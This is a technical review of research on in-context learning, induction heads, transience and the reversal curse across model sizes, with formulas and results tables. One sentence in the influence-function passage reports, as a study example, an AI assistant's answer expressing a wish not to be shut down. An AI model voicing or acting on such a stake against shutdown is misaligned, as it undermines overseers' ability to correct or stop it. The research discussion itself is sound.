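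Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed a formula that accounts for both the number of tasks and the amount of training. They studied regression, classification and a task in which the model estimates the contents of an urn from the balls drawn so far. In each case they treated the transformer's predictions as a mixture of a memorising and a generalising strategy. The memorising strategy has a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

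η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorising than with generalising. K_M and K_G are the complexities of memorising and generalising, each measured as the size of the smallest compressed file that contains the code and data the strategy needs. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the transformer's behaviour.

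Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates. The generalising strategy has the advantage because it needs only a short program, whereas the memorising strategy also needs a list of all the tasks. As training continues, the advantage of memorising in loss accumulates and can eventually outweigh its complexity. The two strategies have equal weight when

N = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

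Adding tasks delays this point because it makes the list longer, which raises the numerator, and makes the two strategies' answers more similar, which lowers the denominator. The exponent makes the delay grow faster than the ratio. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio would quadruple the amount of training needed.

The formula closely matched the transformers' predictions with only three fitted constants for each set-up, including in runs not used in the fit. In regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. It is therefore a good summary of how the number of tasks and the amount of training together affect the model's predictions, at least in settings where two strategies account for almost everything the model does. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks, and they describe their measure of complexity as a simplification.

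The effect of size is less well explained. Models with wider feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer between the attention layers, memorised more. The formula represents this with a lower β, which reduces the penalty on complex strategies, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. But β was chosen to match the behaviour of models at each width, so the formula describes the effect of size without deriving it from anything more basic.

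Wurgaft and colleagues also disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens with very many tasks. In the urn task, even models trained on a large number of tasks drifted slowly towards memorising. On this view, the threshold depends on the length of training, and a model just above it might still memorise eventually. Raventós and colleagues had trained their small regression models for four times as long and found no shift in the threshold. The two results come from different tasks and cover a limited amount of training, so they don't settle the question. The formula allows for an exception, since the delay could become practically infinite if the two strategies gave nearly identical answers.

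### Exact repetition and graded similarity

Burstiness was less reliable with more natural data than with handwritten characters. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on photographs of objects and textures, again using 90% bursty sequences. When the prompt contained three different pictures of the query's class, the model did not develop in-context learning on any of the three datasets, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and DTD. When they replaced the three pictures with exact copies of the query, the model learned in context on all three datasets.

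Their explanation is that the two parts of an induction head are each useful only with the other. One part attends to the preceding token, which links a label to its item, and the other finds the earlier item that matches the current one. With natural photographs, matches are hard to recognise, so the model doesn't begin to learn either part. An exact copy is easy to recognise, which lets the model learn the rest of the mechanism first and then apply it to pictures that are merely similar. In text, the same tokens keep recurring exactly, which may be why in-context learning develops so readily in language models.

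On the handwritten characters, one exact copy in the prompt was enough to produce in-context learning. Bratulić and colleagues conclude that burstiness is not essential. That depends on the definition of burstiness, since an item that occurs twice within nine images from a dataset with 1,600 characters is still strongly clustered. Their result does show that the number of repetitions is not all that matters, because three varied examples failed where exact copies succeeded.

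This can be reconciled with the finding that more varied images promote in-context learning. When Chan and colleagues used a single image per character, the image was the same in every sequence, so it was easy to match but also easy to memorise. In the later experiment, the exact copies occurred within a sequence, but the images of a class still varied from one sequence to the next, so matching became easy while memorising stayed hard.

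Bratulić and colleagues directly tested the effect of making memorisation harder. With only 200 characters and ordinary bursty sequences, their model did not learn in context. They then gave the query's class a wrong label in 20% of all sequences, and in bursty sequences gave the matching examples the same wrong label. Memorised labels became unreliable, but the matching examples in the prompt still had the same label as the query, and the model developed strong in-context learning. Having many rare classes may therefore promote in-context learning mainly by making memorisation difficult, as in Reddy's account.

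The method worked less well on recordings of electrical brain activity. The task had three possible answers, so guessing would give about 33% accuracy. With burstiness alone, accuracy on three new datasets stayed at that level. With exact copies and swapped labels, it rose to 38%, 40% and 48%. The data properties that matter for characters help somewhat with much noisier signals, but they are far from enough for good performance.

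In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) examined real language tasks, where the examples in a prompt can vary in how closely they relate to the query. They fine-tuned four language models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters to translate English into four languages, write database queries and convert sentences into a formal representation. They included up to five solved examples in each training prompt and varied how they selected them.

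Models fine-tuned with randomly selected examples gradually lost the ability to use related examples in the prompt. On high-similarity prompts, they translated worse than models fine-tuned without any examples. Models fine-tuned with the most similar examples available kept this ability but usually did worse on queries that had no close match. They also became somewhat more likely to copy an answer from the prompt, whether or not it belonged to a similar question. Malu and colleagues detected this copying by shuffling the answers in the prompt so that the right answer appeared beside the wrong question.

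The best results came from mixing prompts with random examples, prompts with similar examples, and prompts with one example selected for similarity among random ones. The last kind teaches a model to tell relevant examples from irrelevant ones. The experiment with handwritten characters already included this contrast, because every bursty sequence also contained characters that did not match the query. A simple measure of burstiness, such as how often related items occur together, would not capture this contrast.

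These models had already learned to use examples in pretraining, so the experiment shows which data preserve in-context learning but can't show which data create it. The models lost this ability under random selection in almost all of the 32 combinations of model, language and test set, which is some evidence that the direction of the effect holds between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. However, the models came from different families and had different pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

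### The same statistics in people

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield tested whether people respond to the distribution of training examples in the same way. Across their experiments, 530 people learned to choose a number for a picture in the centre of a screen. A ring of seven pictures and seven numbers surrounded it, and one of the seven pictures was a copy of the central one. The correct number was always three steps clockwise from the copy. Nobody told the participants this rule. They could discover it from feedback or memorise the number for each picture.

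Four groups of 30 people trained with Zipfian exponents of 0, 1, 2 and 4. Their accuracy during training was similar, but later tests showed that they had learned different things. The group trained at an exponent of 0 correctly answered 85.7% of questions about new pictures, which required the rule, and 7.3% of questions that required memory. The group trained at an exponent of 4 scored 17.0% and 97.4%. Guessing would give about 10%. Both people and small transformers with two attention layers switched from the rule to memory at an exponent of around 1. A preregistered replication with new participants confirmed the results for people.

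The task itself offers a simpler explanation for much of the agreement between people and a network with two attention layers. Their agreement therefore doesn't establish that the switching point is independent of size, even though they differ enormously in capacity. When all pictures are equally common, each one recurs too rarely to be worth memorising, and when a few pictures make up most of the trials, a learner can do well without looking for a rule. Many learners would therefore have a reason to change strategy as the exponent rises. This would not determine the exact exponent at which they switch, which probably also depends on the number of pictures and the length of training. Not every learner responds this way, since recurrent and feed-forward networks learned the training task but failed to find the rule.

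The study also casts doubt on the idea that both abilities generally coexist at an exponent of 1. Only 5 of 127 people did well on both tests. Among the transformers, 6.7% scored above chance on both, but these had merely memorised some pictures and learned to pick a random label from the prompt. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield got better results with a non-Zipfian distribution, drawing half of the central pictures from a uniform distribution and half from one with an exponent of 2. About 62% of the transformers and 34% of the people then learned both the rule and the individual pictures. Learning both seems to depend on having some items that recur very often and enough trials with rare ones, and a Zipfian curve is only one way to provide this.

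People and transformers responded clearly differently to the order of the examples. People who trained on the varied pictures first and the repetitive ones later applied the rule better than those who trained in the reverse order, and both groups remembered individual pictures equally well. The transformers learned whichever strategy suited the first half of training and then lost it in the second half. Both orders contained the same overall mix of pictures, so the frequencies alone could not predict what people or transformers would know at the end.

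## Does the in-context learning account hold in larger models and after longer training?

Transformers can lose in-context learning even when their training data stay the same. Chan and colleagues stopped their experiments after 500,000 training steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained the same 12-layer transformer on the same handwritten characters for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked and then declined, a pattern known as transience, while accuracy on memorised labels slowly increased. The training loss kept falling, so a developer who monitored only the loss would have missed the decline in in-context learning.

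Chan and colleagues had already observed a decline in in-context learning in runs where some sequences were not bursty. This was expected because the prompts in those sequences did not contain the answer, so the model had to memorise it. In the longer runs, every prompt contained the answer, and copying still faded even though it could have solved the whole task.

### What delays the loss

The data properties that promote in-context learning mostly delayed its loss as well. Increasing the number of characters from 1,600 to 12,800 raised the peak in in-context learning and slowed its decline. With a Zipfian exponent of 1, in-context learning peaked much later and then declined gradually. With an exponent of 2, it never appeared.

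Using more drawings of each character raised the peak in in-context learning but made the decline steeper. Singh and colleagues also compared two datasets of 256,000 images. The one with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each sustained in-context learning better than the one with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each, possibly because each character appeared less often and was harder to memorise.

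Another experiment replaced the images with the numerical representations of tokens from the Llama language models, grouped into 3,200 classes of five. Whenever in-context learning appeared, it again faded, and sooner than with the images. This task is somewhat closer to language, although the model was still only matching items to labels.

Wider models reached higher peaks and declined more slowly. Depth made no consistent difference, and a model with 18 layers reached a lower peak than one with 12.

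The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values. At moderate strength it stopped the decline throughout the experiments, but the regularised models memorised little or nothing. Singh and colleagues got both in-context learning and memorisation in their transformer only by stopping training at the right time.

### Competition between copying and memorising

Singh and colleagues suggested that copying and memorising compete for space in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer's layers use to pass information to one another. This list is longer in wider models. To test this explanation, they trained some models on data that required copying and others on data that required memorising. Extra width consistently improved memorising but not copying. Wider models therefore probably kept in-context learning for longer because there was less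 competition, not because they were better at copying.

In-context learning still faded when regularisation applied only to the attention layers. It lasted longer when regularisation applied only to the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located stored information, or only to the part of the network that processes the images.

Competition between copying and memorising does not by itself explain why memorising should win when both work. Singh and colleagues proposed, but did not test, that copying always remains slightly imprecise because attention gives a little weight to items that do not match. A memorised label does not depend on finding a match. Over millions of steps, even a very small difference in loss could favour memorising.

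Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) revised this account in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They reproduced the decline in a transformer with only two attention layers, using prompts with two labelled characters and a query. To their surprise, the network still depended on the labels in the prompt after the decline. It used its memory to choose between them and ignored which character each label accompanied. When the correct label was missing from the prompt, the network did little better than chance. When the correct label was present but next to the wrong character, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time.

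The two methods also used nearly the same second layer, which finds a label and copies it to the output. They differed in the first layer, whose heads at first attended to the preceding token, as an induction head requires, and later attended to their own position. Replacing the second layer with the version from the end of training barely changed the network's behaviour at any point after the initial learning phase.

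This sharing helps explain why in-context learning appears at all if the network eventually relies on memory instead. The researchers trained the network on labels that changed from one sequence to the next, so that it could succeed only by copying, and it learned very slowly. When they gave it the second layer from a fully trained network, it learned quickly. The memory-based method therefore seems to help build a component that copying requires. However, once the memory-based method had fully formed, in-context learning no longer emerged.

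A simplified loss function reproduces this sequence of events:

L = (L_copy + μ) × L_memory + α × L_overlap

L_copy and L_memory measure how far each method is from being fully learned. The constant μ is the disadvantage copying still has once fully learned, and the last term penalises having both versions of the first layer at once. Copying is faster to learn, so it appears first. If μ is above zero, only the memory-based method can bring the loss to zero, and it eventually replaces copying. If μ is zero, copying remains permanently.

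Experiments tested this by using exact copies of the query as the matching examples in the prompt, which should make copying as accurate as memory. In-context learning then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of decline in the 12-layer transformer from the 2023 experiments. Without exact copies, the larger transformer lost in-context learning much more slowly than the small one and still had some when the run ended. The two networks differed in more than size, so this comparison does not show that size slows the decline.

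Bratulić and colleagues had found that exact copies help in-context learning appear, and these results suggest that exact copies also help it last. Words in a text recur as exact copies, which is one reason to expect in-context learning to last longer in language models than in models trained on varied images.

### A wider model that needed more variety

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise and decline in a task closer to language modelling. Each training sequence came from one of a fixed set of Markov chains. Each chain had ten states and a table giving the probability of moving from each state to the next. A two-layer transformer had to predict the next state at every point in the sequence.

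The transformer could store the tables, judge which of them best fitted the sequence so far, and predict from those. Alternatively, it could ignore the stored tables and estimate the probability that state j follows state i from the sequence itself:

P(j | i) = (1 + n_ij) / (10 + n_i)

Here n_i is the number of times state i has occurred, and n_ij is the number of times state j came next. If state 3 has occurred 20 times and state 7 followed it 12 times, the estimate is 13/30, or about 43%. This method works equally well for tables outside the training set. Predictions from stored tables are more accurate for tables in the training set but less accurate for new ones.

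With a moderate number of tables, the transformer first relied on stored tables, then switched to estimating from the sequence, and then slowly returned to the stored tables. Its predictions for new tables improved and then worsened. Park and colleagues could predict this pattern from the mixture of methods measured on the training tables alone, which supports their view that transience results from competition between methods.

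In this experiment, a model four times as wide as the original needed 1,024 tables before it estimated probabilities from the sequence, 16 times as many as the original needed. Park and colleagues reasoned that the wider model could have learned to do this just as well, but that it memorised tables faster. They note that Kirsch and colleagues had earlier reported the opposite, that greater width speeds up this kind of in-context learning.

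Raventós and colleagues also found that a larger transformer needed a greater variety of tasks, but in the 2023 experiments on handwritten characters, extra width protected in-context learning. Extra width may speed up memorisation while also leaving more room for both methods, with the balance depending on the task. The amount of variety required depends on the model as well as the data, and a threshold measured in a small model could be far too low for a larger one.

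### Do language models lose in-context learning?

In 2023, Singh and colleagues noted that nobody had yet documented the transience of in-context learning in a large language model. They suggested that the large vocabulary of natural language and its Zipfian word frequencies might have delayed it. They also warned that transience could eventually show up as developers increasingly train small models on far more text than usual.

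The Pythia models can be used to check this because their developers saved copies throughout training. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the prompt contained ten random tokens and a target token, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first ten again. The model had to produce the target. Such a sequence almost certainly doesn't appear in the training text, so a correct answer has to come from the prompt.

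At the end of training (143,000 steps), every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters copied correctly in at least 98.6% of cases, so the ability to copy had not faded. The models' ability to translate single words after a few examples was still improving late in training. Four Llama models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, which Meta trained on much more text than Pythia, all scored 100% on the same copying test.

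In the experiments with characters, a model could eventually memorise every label it needed. But text always contains names and phrases that are too rare to memorise, so copying them from earlier in a document continues to lower the loss. Exact repetition and weight decay, a form of regularisation common in language model training, may also help preserve this copying. The Pythia results do not show which of these explanations is correct, or whether a subtler form of in-context learning might decline while simple copying persists.

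### When induction heads form in ordinary text

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* tested whether model size affects when induction heads form. The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 50 million, 125 million and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size (the number of sequences processed before each parameter update) and the context size (the number of tokens in each sequence). They also examined six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

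To detect induction heads, the researchers gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. At each token's second occurrence, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the first occurrence. They tracked how strongly the best head did this during training and took the start of the steep rise in that measure as the point when induction heads formed.

Across 35 models, both batch size and context size predicted when induction heads formed. Model size was the only predictor without a significant effect (p = 0.966), although this does not prove that it has no effect. After removing model size, the researchers obtained the equation

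N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where N is the number of training tokens before induction heads form, B is the batch size, C is the context size and T is e^13.26, or about 574,000. With a batch size of 128 and a context size of 1,024, the calculation is

N ≈ 574,000 × 21.3 × 13.9 ≈ 170 million tokens

Each update then processes 128 × 1,024 = 131,072 tokens, so induction heads should form after about 1,300 updates. Doubling the batch size would make them form after about 23% fewer updates but about 55% more tokens.

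The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates how well the equation works, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, so the predicted and observed values both include B and C. A stricter test fitted the equation to 28 models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. Over five such splits, the equation explained between 77% and 93% of the variance. Adding model size to the equation barely changed these predictions, which is better evidence that its effect is small than the p-value alone.

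The result seems to conflict with Trott's finding that heads attending to the preceding token appeared earlier in larger Pythia models. However, these heads are only one part of the induction mechanism, and Trott compared models with the same batch and context sizes. A modest effect of model size would be harder to detect when batch and context size also vary, because their effects are large. The timing in Pythia is also imprecise, since no copies of the models were saved between steps 512 and 1,000.

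For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context size of 2,048, the equation predicts that the attention pattern starts to form after about 390 updates. This is roughly consistent with Niu and colleagues' finding that the 12-billion-parameter model began to copy random sequences between steps 512 and 1,000, since correct copying begins somewhat after the pattern starts to form.

A theoretical result suggests that model size may not matter here. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified two-layer transformer whose number of parameters grows with the square of its width. They proved that if all parameters start at zero and the data are perfectly symmetrical, training can change the parameters in only 19 independent ways, however wide the model is. In experiments, only three of the 19 were needed for an induction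 head. These three play the same roles as the three numbers in Reddy's reduced network.

The items and labels in that task were random each time, so memorising could not help. Model width mattered a great deal in the experiments of Park and colleagues and of Raventós and colleagues, where memorising did help. Model size may therefore affect in-context learning mainly by changing how strongly memorising competes with it. This would reconcile the results, but none of the experiments tested it directly.

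Muşat and colleagues proved that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, but in experiments on ordinary text, longer contexts reduced the number of updates needed to form one. A longer sequence makes the right token harder to find, but in ordinary text it also provides more repetition and more tokens per update, which seem to outweigh the difficulty.

### How much repetition is enough

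The same study of GPT-2 and Pythia models also varied the proportion of text chunks that contained a repeated pair of tokens, while holding batch and context size constant. More repetition made induction heads develop more strongly but did not significantly change when in training they formed. When only 30% of chunks contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

They then varied the frequency and the reliability of repetition separately. Frequency, P_A, is the proportion of all tokens that repeat an earlier token, and reliability, P_B, is the proportion of these repeats after which the same token follows as before. The researchers trained 60 models on artificial text that imitated the word pairs of English, with a different combination of frequency and reliability for almost every model. The boundary between success and failure was approximately

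P_B = 0.156 × P_A^(−0.378)

| Repetition frequency | Reliability at the boundary |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 16% |

The boundary is where the fitted score for induction heads reaches the midpoint of its scale, so weaker heads can form slightly below it. Reliability matters more than frequency. Induction heads formed when frequency was 10% and reliability was 90%, but not when the two values were reversed, even though 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. If a token recurs often but something different follows it each time, copying what followed it before does little to improve the model's predictions.

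In its last experiment, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* compared artificial languages with Zipfian, bell-shaped and uniform token frequencies. In some, each token influenced the next, and in some of these the tokens also fell into categories, a little like nouns and verbs. No language produced induction heads when frequency and reliability were both 10%. When both were 90%, every language in which tokens influenced the next token produced them, whatever the shape of its frequency distribution.

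Zipfian frequencies mattered only near the boundary where induction heads begin to form. At a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, induction heads formed only in the Zipfian language that also had categories. Zipfian frequencies therefore seem to help when there is barely enough repetition, but they can't replace repetition. Chan and colleagues found that Zipfian frequencies allowed copying and memorising to coexist. The experiment with artificial languages does not contradict this, because it did not test memorising.

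The experiments on the boundary and on Zipfian frequencies used only two-layer models with 50 million parameters, so the claim that size does not matter applies only to when induction heads form, not to how much repetition they need. In the tasks with competing methods, a similar threshold for variety changed by a factor of 8 or 16 as models grew.

### From copying to learning from examples

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. If so, a rule for when induction heads form would also apply to few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disagree. According to Niu and colleagues' summary of their findings, few-shot learning depends mainly on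 different heads, called function vector heads, which produce a compact internal representation of the task. These heads develop from induction heads as pretraining continues.

On this view, induction heads are a stage in the development of few-shot learning, but when they form does not predict how well a model will eventually learn from examples. The change from one kind of head to the other resembles what happened in the two-layer network, where heads also took on a new role during training. That network lost an ability in the process, while language models seem to gain one.

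Even simple copying requires more than the right attention pattern. The formation times for Pythia included a model with 70 million parameters, yet that model failed almost completely at copying random sequences. Niu and colleagues also gave the models several harder tasks, and the final accuracies varied widely:

| Task | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a token after a repeated sequence | 4.8% | 51.8% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
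| The same, with five different random tokens inserted each time | 0.6% | 17.9% | 64.9% | 71.9% | 86.5% | 84.4% |
| Learn from examples to repeat the second of four tokens | 0.0% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 15.7% | 18.4% | 22.4% |
| Choose between two labels according to which token is present, among ten distractors | 18.6% | 37.1% | 65.7% | 65.0% | 60.5% | 66.9% |

Models with at least 410 million parameters were almost perfect at simple copying, so that test alone would suggest that further growth makes no difference. When random tokens were inserted into the sequence, performance continued to improve with size, though not at every step. The task with distractors showed almost no improvement, and a model that always gave the same one of the two labels would already score about 50% on it. Whether in-context learning improves with size may therefore depend on the task.

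Niu and colleagues found that word translation improved gradually with model size, a trend they could describe with a simple power law. This task combines a pattern in the prompt with vocabulary stored in the parameters, so larger models may do better because they store more vocabulary. On a task that required models to swap the capitals of two countries and answer against their stored knowledge, performance fluctuated considerably during training.

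Token frequency in the training data did affect copying at every model size. Niu and colleagues compared sequences of common tokens with sequences of rare ones. Counting every token in the training data was impractical, so they estimated frequency from each token's position in the model's vocabulary list, which common tokens usually enter first. Models copied rare tokens less accurately, although copying should not depend on what the token is. The gap in accuracy was largest at around step 1,000, when copying first appeared. It then shrank, and the correlation between accuracy and vocabulary position levelled off at about 0.7 in strength after roughly 20,000 steps. The gap was similar in all models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

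This suggests that neither larger models nor longer training would remove the gap. But the evidence is correlational, and frequency is probably not the only factor. The models were better at copying whole English words than tokens from any part of the vocabulary list, including the part with the most common tokens. Rare tokens are often fragments or unusual strings, which may be harder to copy for reasons other than their rarity.

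### Which claims survive

Saying that an explanation "holds at any size" can mean four things, and the one with the most support is that the effect has the same direction at every size. More variety in the training tasks favours in-context learning over memorising in both narrow and wide transformers, and common tokens are easier to copy in every model large enough to copy. The evidence on repetition is less complete. Experiments that deliberately changed how often token pairs recur show a clear effect, but only in models of 50 million parameters.

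The claim about mathematical form holds for the timing of induction heads. One equation fits models from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and its constants also appear to stay the same. But the variety of data needed to prevent memorising rose steeply with model width in two artificial tasks, and nobody has measured how the threshold for repetition in the data changes with model size.

Simple copying is absent from the smallest Pythia models, becomes reliable at 410 million parameters and is still present at 12 billion. In-context learning consistently faded with longer training in small transformers trained on artificial data, but copying has not faded in the language models tested. All of these controlled tests used models far smaller than frontier models, and the tests that changed the training data used much smaller models than those that only measured finished models.

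## Does the failure to infer "B is A" appear at every model size?

Experiments on the reversal curse have altered the training data of much larger models than experiments on in-context learning have. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with up to 175 billion parameters on statements about invented people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". A model could often answer a question about Hawthorne afterward, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, it did no better than chance.

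Whether the failure appears at other sizes depends on how it is defined. It could mean that training on a fact in one order doesn't enable a model to recall it in the other, which concerns what the parameters learn, or that a finished model answers reversed questions incorrectly. A model with the first failure could still answer reversed questions correctly if its training text contained both orders or if it worked out the answer step by step.

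"A is B" is shorthand for a wider class of statements. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) writes a fact as A R B and its reverse as B R⁻¹ A, where R is a relation and R⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, the reverse of "Alice's husband is Bob" is "Bob's wife is Alice". Swapping A and B without inverting the relation is not always valid. A spaniel is a dog, but a dog need not be a spaniel, so a model that doesn't infer the second from the first isn't making a mistake.

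### Fine-tuning on invented people

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate names and descriptions for three groups of 30 people. In the first group the name always came before the description, and in the second the description always came first. The third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to show the models that such statements can be reversed. They worded each statement 30 ways in each order used, which made 3,600 short documents. Since the people were invented, the models could not have learned about them in pretraining.

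When the training data gave people's descriptions before their names, the largest GPT-3 model was 96.7% accurate at giving the name from the description, but 0.1% accurate at giving the description from the name. When names came first in training, accuracy was 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because answers had to match exactly, which is harder for a whole description than for a name.

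Accuracy can hide partial learning, as it did in the small models of Khaddaj and colleagues. Berglund and colleagues therefore also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same data. If a model had learned anything about the reverse direction, then for a description d, its correct name n and a random name n′, one would expect

P(n | d) > P(n′ | d)

The experiment covered four model sizes, with three training runs each. The table gives the logarithms of the two probabilities, averaged over the three runs. A number closer to zero means a more probable name. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the prompt contained the statement in one order and the model had to give it in the other.

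| GPT-3 model | Correct name | Random name | Accuracy with the statement in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −10.84 | −10.32 | 97–100% |
| 1.3 billion | −10.56 | −9.98 | 100% |
| 6.7 billion | −10.39 | −9.62 | 100% |
| 175 billion | −13.61 | −13.41 | 100% |

The correct name was slightly less probable than the random one in 11 of the 12 runs, and no run showed a statistically significant difference. With only 30 facts per run, the test could have missed a small effect. But a weak ability that grows with size should have made the correct name more probable, at least in the larger models. The low values for the largest model come from a single run in which both names were very improbable.

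The researchers chose their training settings on the 350-million-parameter model and reused them for the larger ones, which might have put the larger models at a disadvantage. This is unlikely to explain the result, because reverse accuracy was near zero under every setting they tried on both that model and a 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 model. More data did not help either. With 100 people per group and 100 wordings of each statement, the smallest GPT-3 model reached 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order but scored 0.0% in reverse.

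Another of their experiments used instructions instead of biographical facts. Some Llama-1 models were trained on instructions of the form "Answer *question* with *answer*", and others on the form "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*". For 1,000 of the 1,100 question-answer pairs, the training data also contained an example of the question followed by its answer. The other 100 pairs served as the test. Models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters all scored above 80% when the instructions put the question first, and below 7% when they put the answer first. Even those few correct answers were probably luck, because a model can sometimes guess a suitable answer from among those it has learned.

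The last column of the table shows that these models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the curse concerns facts stored in the parameters. However, the prompts also contained three solved examples, which may have helped. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) gave models a sentence relating a father and a son, then a prompt that reversed the relation. GPT-2 strongly preferred the wrong name even after training on web-scale text, but Mistral, a later and larger model, appeared to have overcome this problem. Reversing a statement in the prompt may require a certain model size or amount of training, at least without solved examples.

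### Evidence from pretraining

A model might form more flexible associations if it learned the facts during pretraining rather than from fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave six attributes, such as date of birth, university and employer.

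The models then trained on reversed questions about half of the people, such as who was born on a given date in a given city, and the test asked the same kinds of question about the other half. This practice made the test easier, but accuracy was still near zero, even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. The same kind of model could answer ordinary questions about an attribute with an average accuracy above 96% when its training data included five differently worded and ordered versions of each biography.

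The results improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li put some or all of the attributes before the name in the training text. They describe the failure as independent of model size, but they tested a fairly narrow range of sizes. Their largest models had roughly half a billion parameters, about 5.5 times as many as the smallest GPT-2 model. Reverse accuracy did not improve at that size in any of the three architectures they tested, on data that included biographies of up to 5 million people in many different wordings.

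Much larger models are too expensive to retrain for such a test. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, instead estimated how a finished model would change if its training data contained one more text. For a text z, the estimated effect on the log-probability f of a given answer is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)^(−1) ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters and L is the loss on the text. −∇L is the direction in which training on the text moves the parameters, and ∇f is the direction that makes the answer more probable. The term between them adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A text therefore has a large positive influence if training on it would make the answer more probable.

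One test used the invented fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Texts that mentioned the office before the name strongly influenced the model's ability to complete this sentence, even when the wording changed. Texts that mentioned the name first had much less influence. Deleting the office from those texts did not change their influence, so it came from the name alone.

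The order also mattered for translation. For a prompt that asked for a translation from English into Mandarin, the most influential texts mostly contained English sentences followed by their Mandarin versions. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the order reduced the influence by at least a factor of ten. In an example they print in full, the influence fell by less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but 0.030 is close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

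These tests involved models with up to 52 billion parameters, and the effect of order on translation was similar at different sizes. Other kinds of generalisation did change with size. Larger models had learned to connect texts by meaning, but they still did not connect a fact with its reverse. For example, when an AI assistant's answer expressed a wish not to be shut down, the texts with the most influence on an 810-million-parameter model merely shared some words with the answer, while those with the most influence on the 52-billion-parameter model shared its theme, such as a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

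The estimates describe small changes around a model's final parameters, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the estimates could miss abilities that develop through larger changes during training. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this limitation by training their models in full, but their models were about a hundred times smaller. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

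Newer models fail in the same way. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained a small model from scratch on 20,000 invented facts, showing it 200 of them in only one direction and the rest in both. After standard next-token training, the model scored near 0% on the reverse of those 200. Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 also scored near 0% after fine-tuning on three other sets of invented facts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, report near-zero success for a pretrained 1-billion-parameter model, although changing its training data raised this to 50%.

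With ordinary training on facts stated in only one order, models recall almost none of them in the reverse order, from small models trained from scratch up to GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues found that extra capacity lets a model learn rarer facts, but in the reversal experiments it did not make up for the missing order. Above 52 billion parameters, the only evidence is from GPT-3, a 2020 model that was fine-tuned on a small dataset.

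### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4, without any fine-tuning, on facts about real people. They asked it to name the mother and father of each of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb. GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked to name a child of each of these parents, it gave the celebrity's name in 33% of cases. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son.

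The same paper also gives a score of 28% for the second question, which differs from the 33% because of the scoring. The researchers asked each question ten times, partly because GPT-4 might correctly name a sibling of the celebrity instead. For the 33% figure, a pair counts as a success if at least one of the ten answers was the celebrity. The 28% is probably the average share of correct answers, which is how the paper describes its score for GPT-3.5. If so, the small difference means that GPT-4 usually named the celebrity in most of its ten answers or in none.

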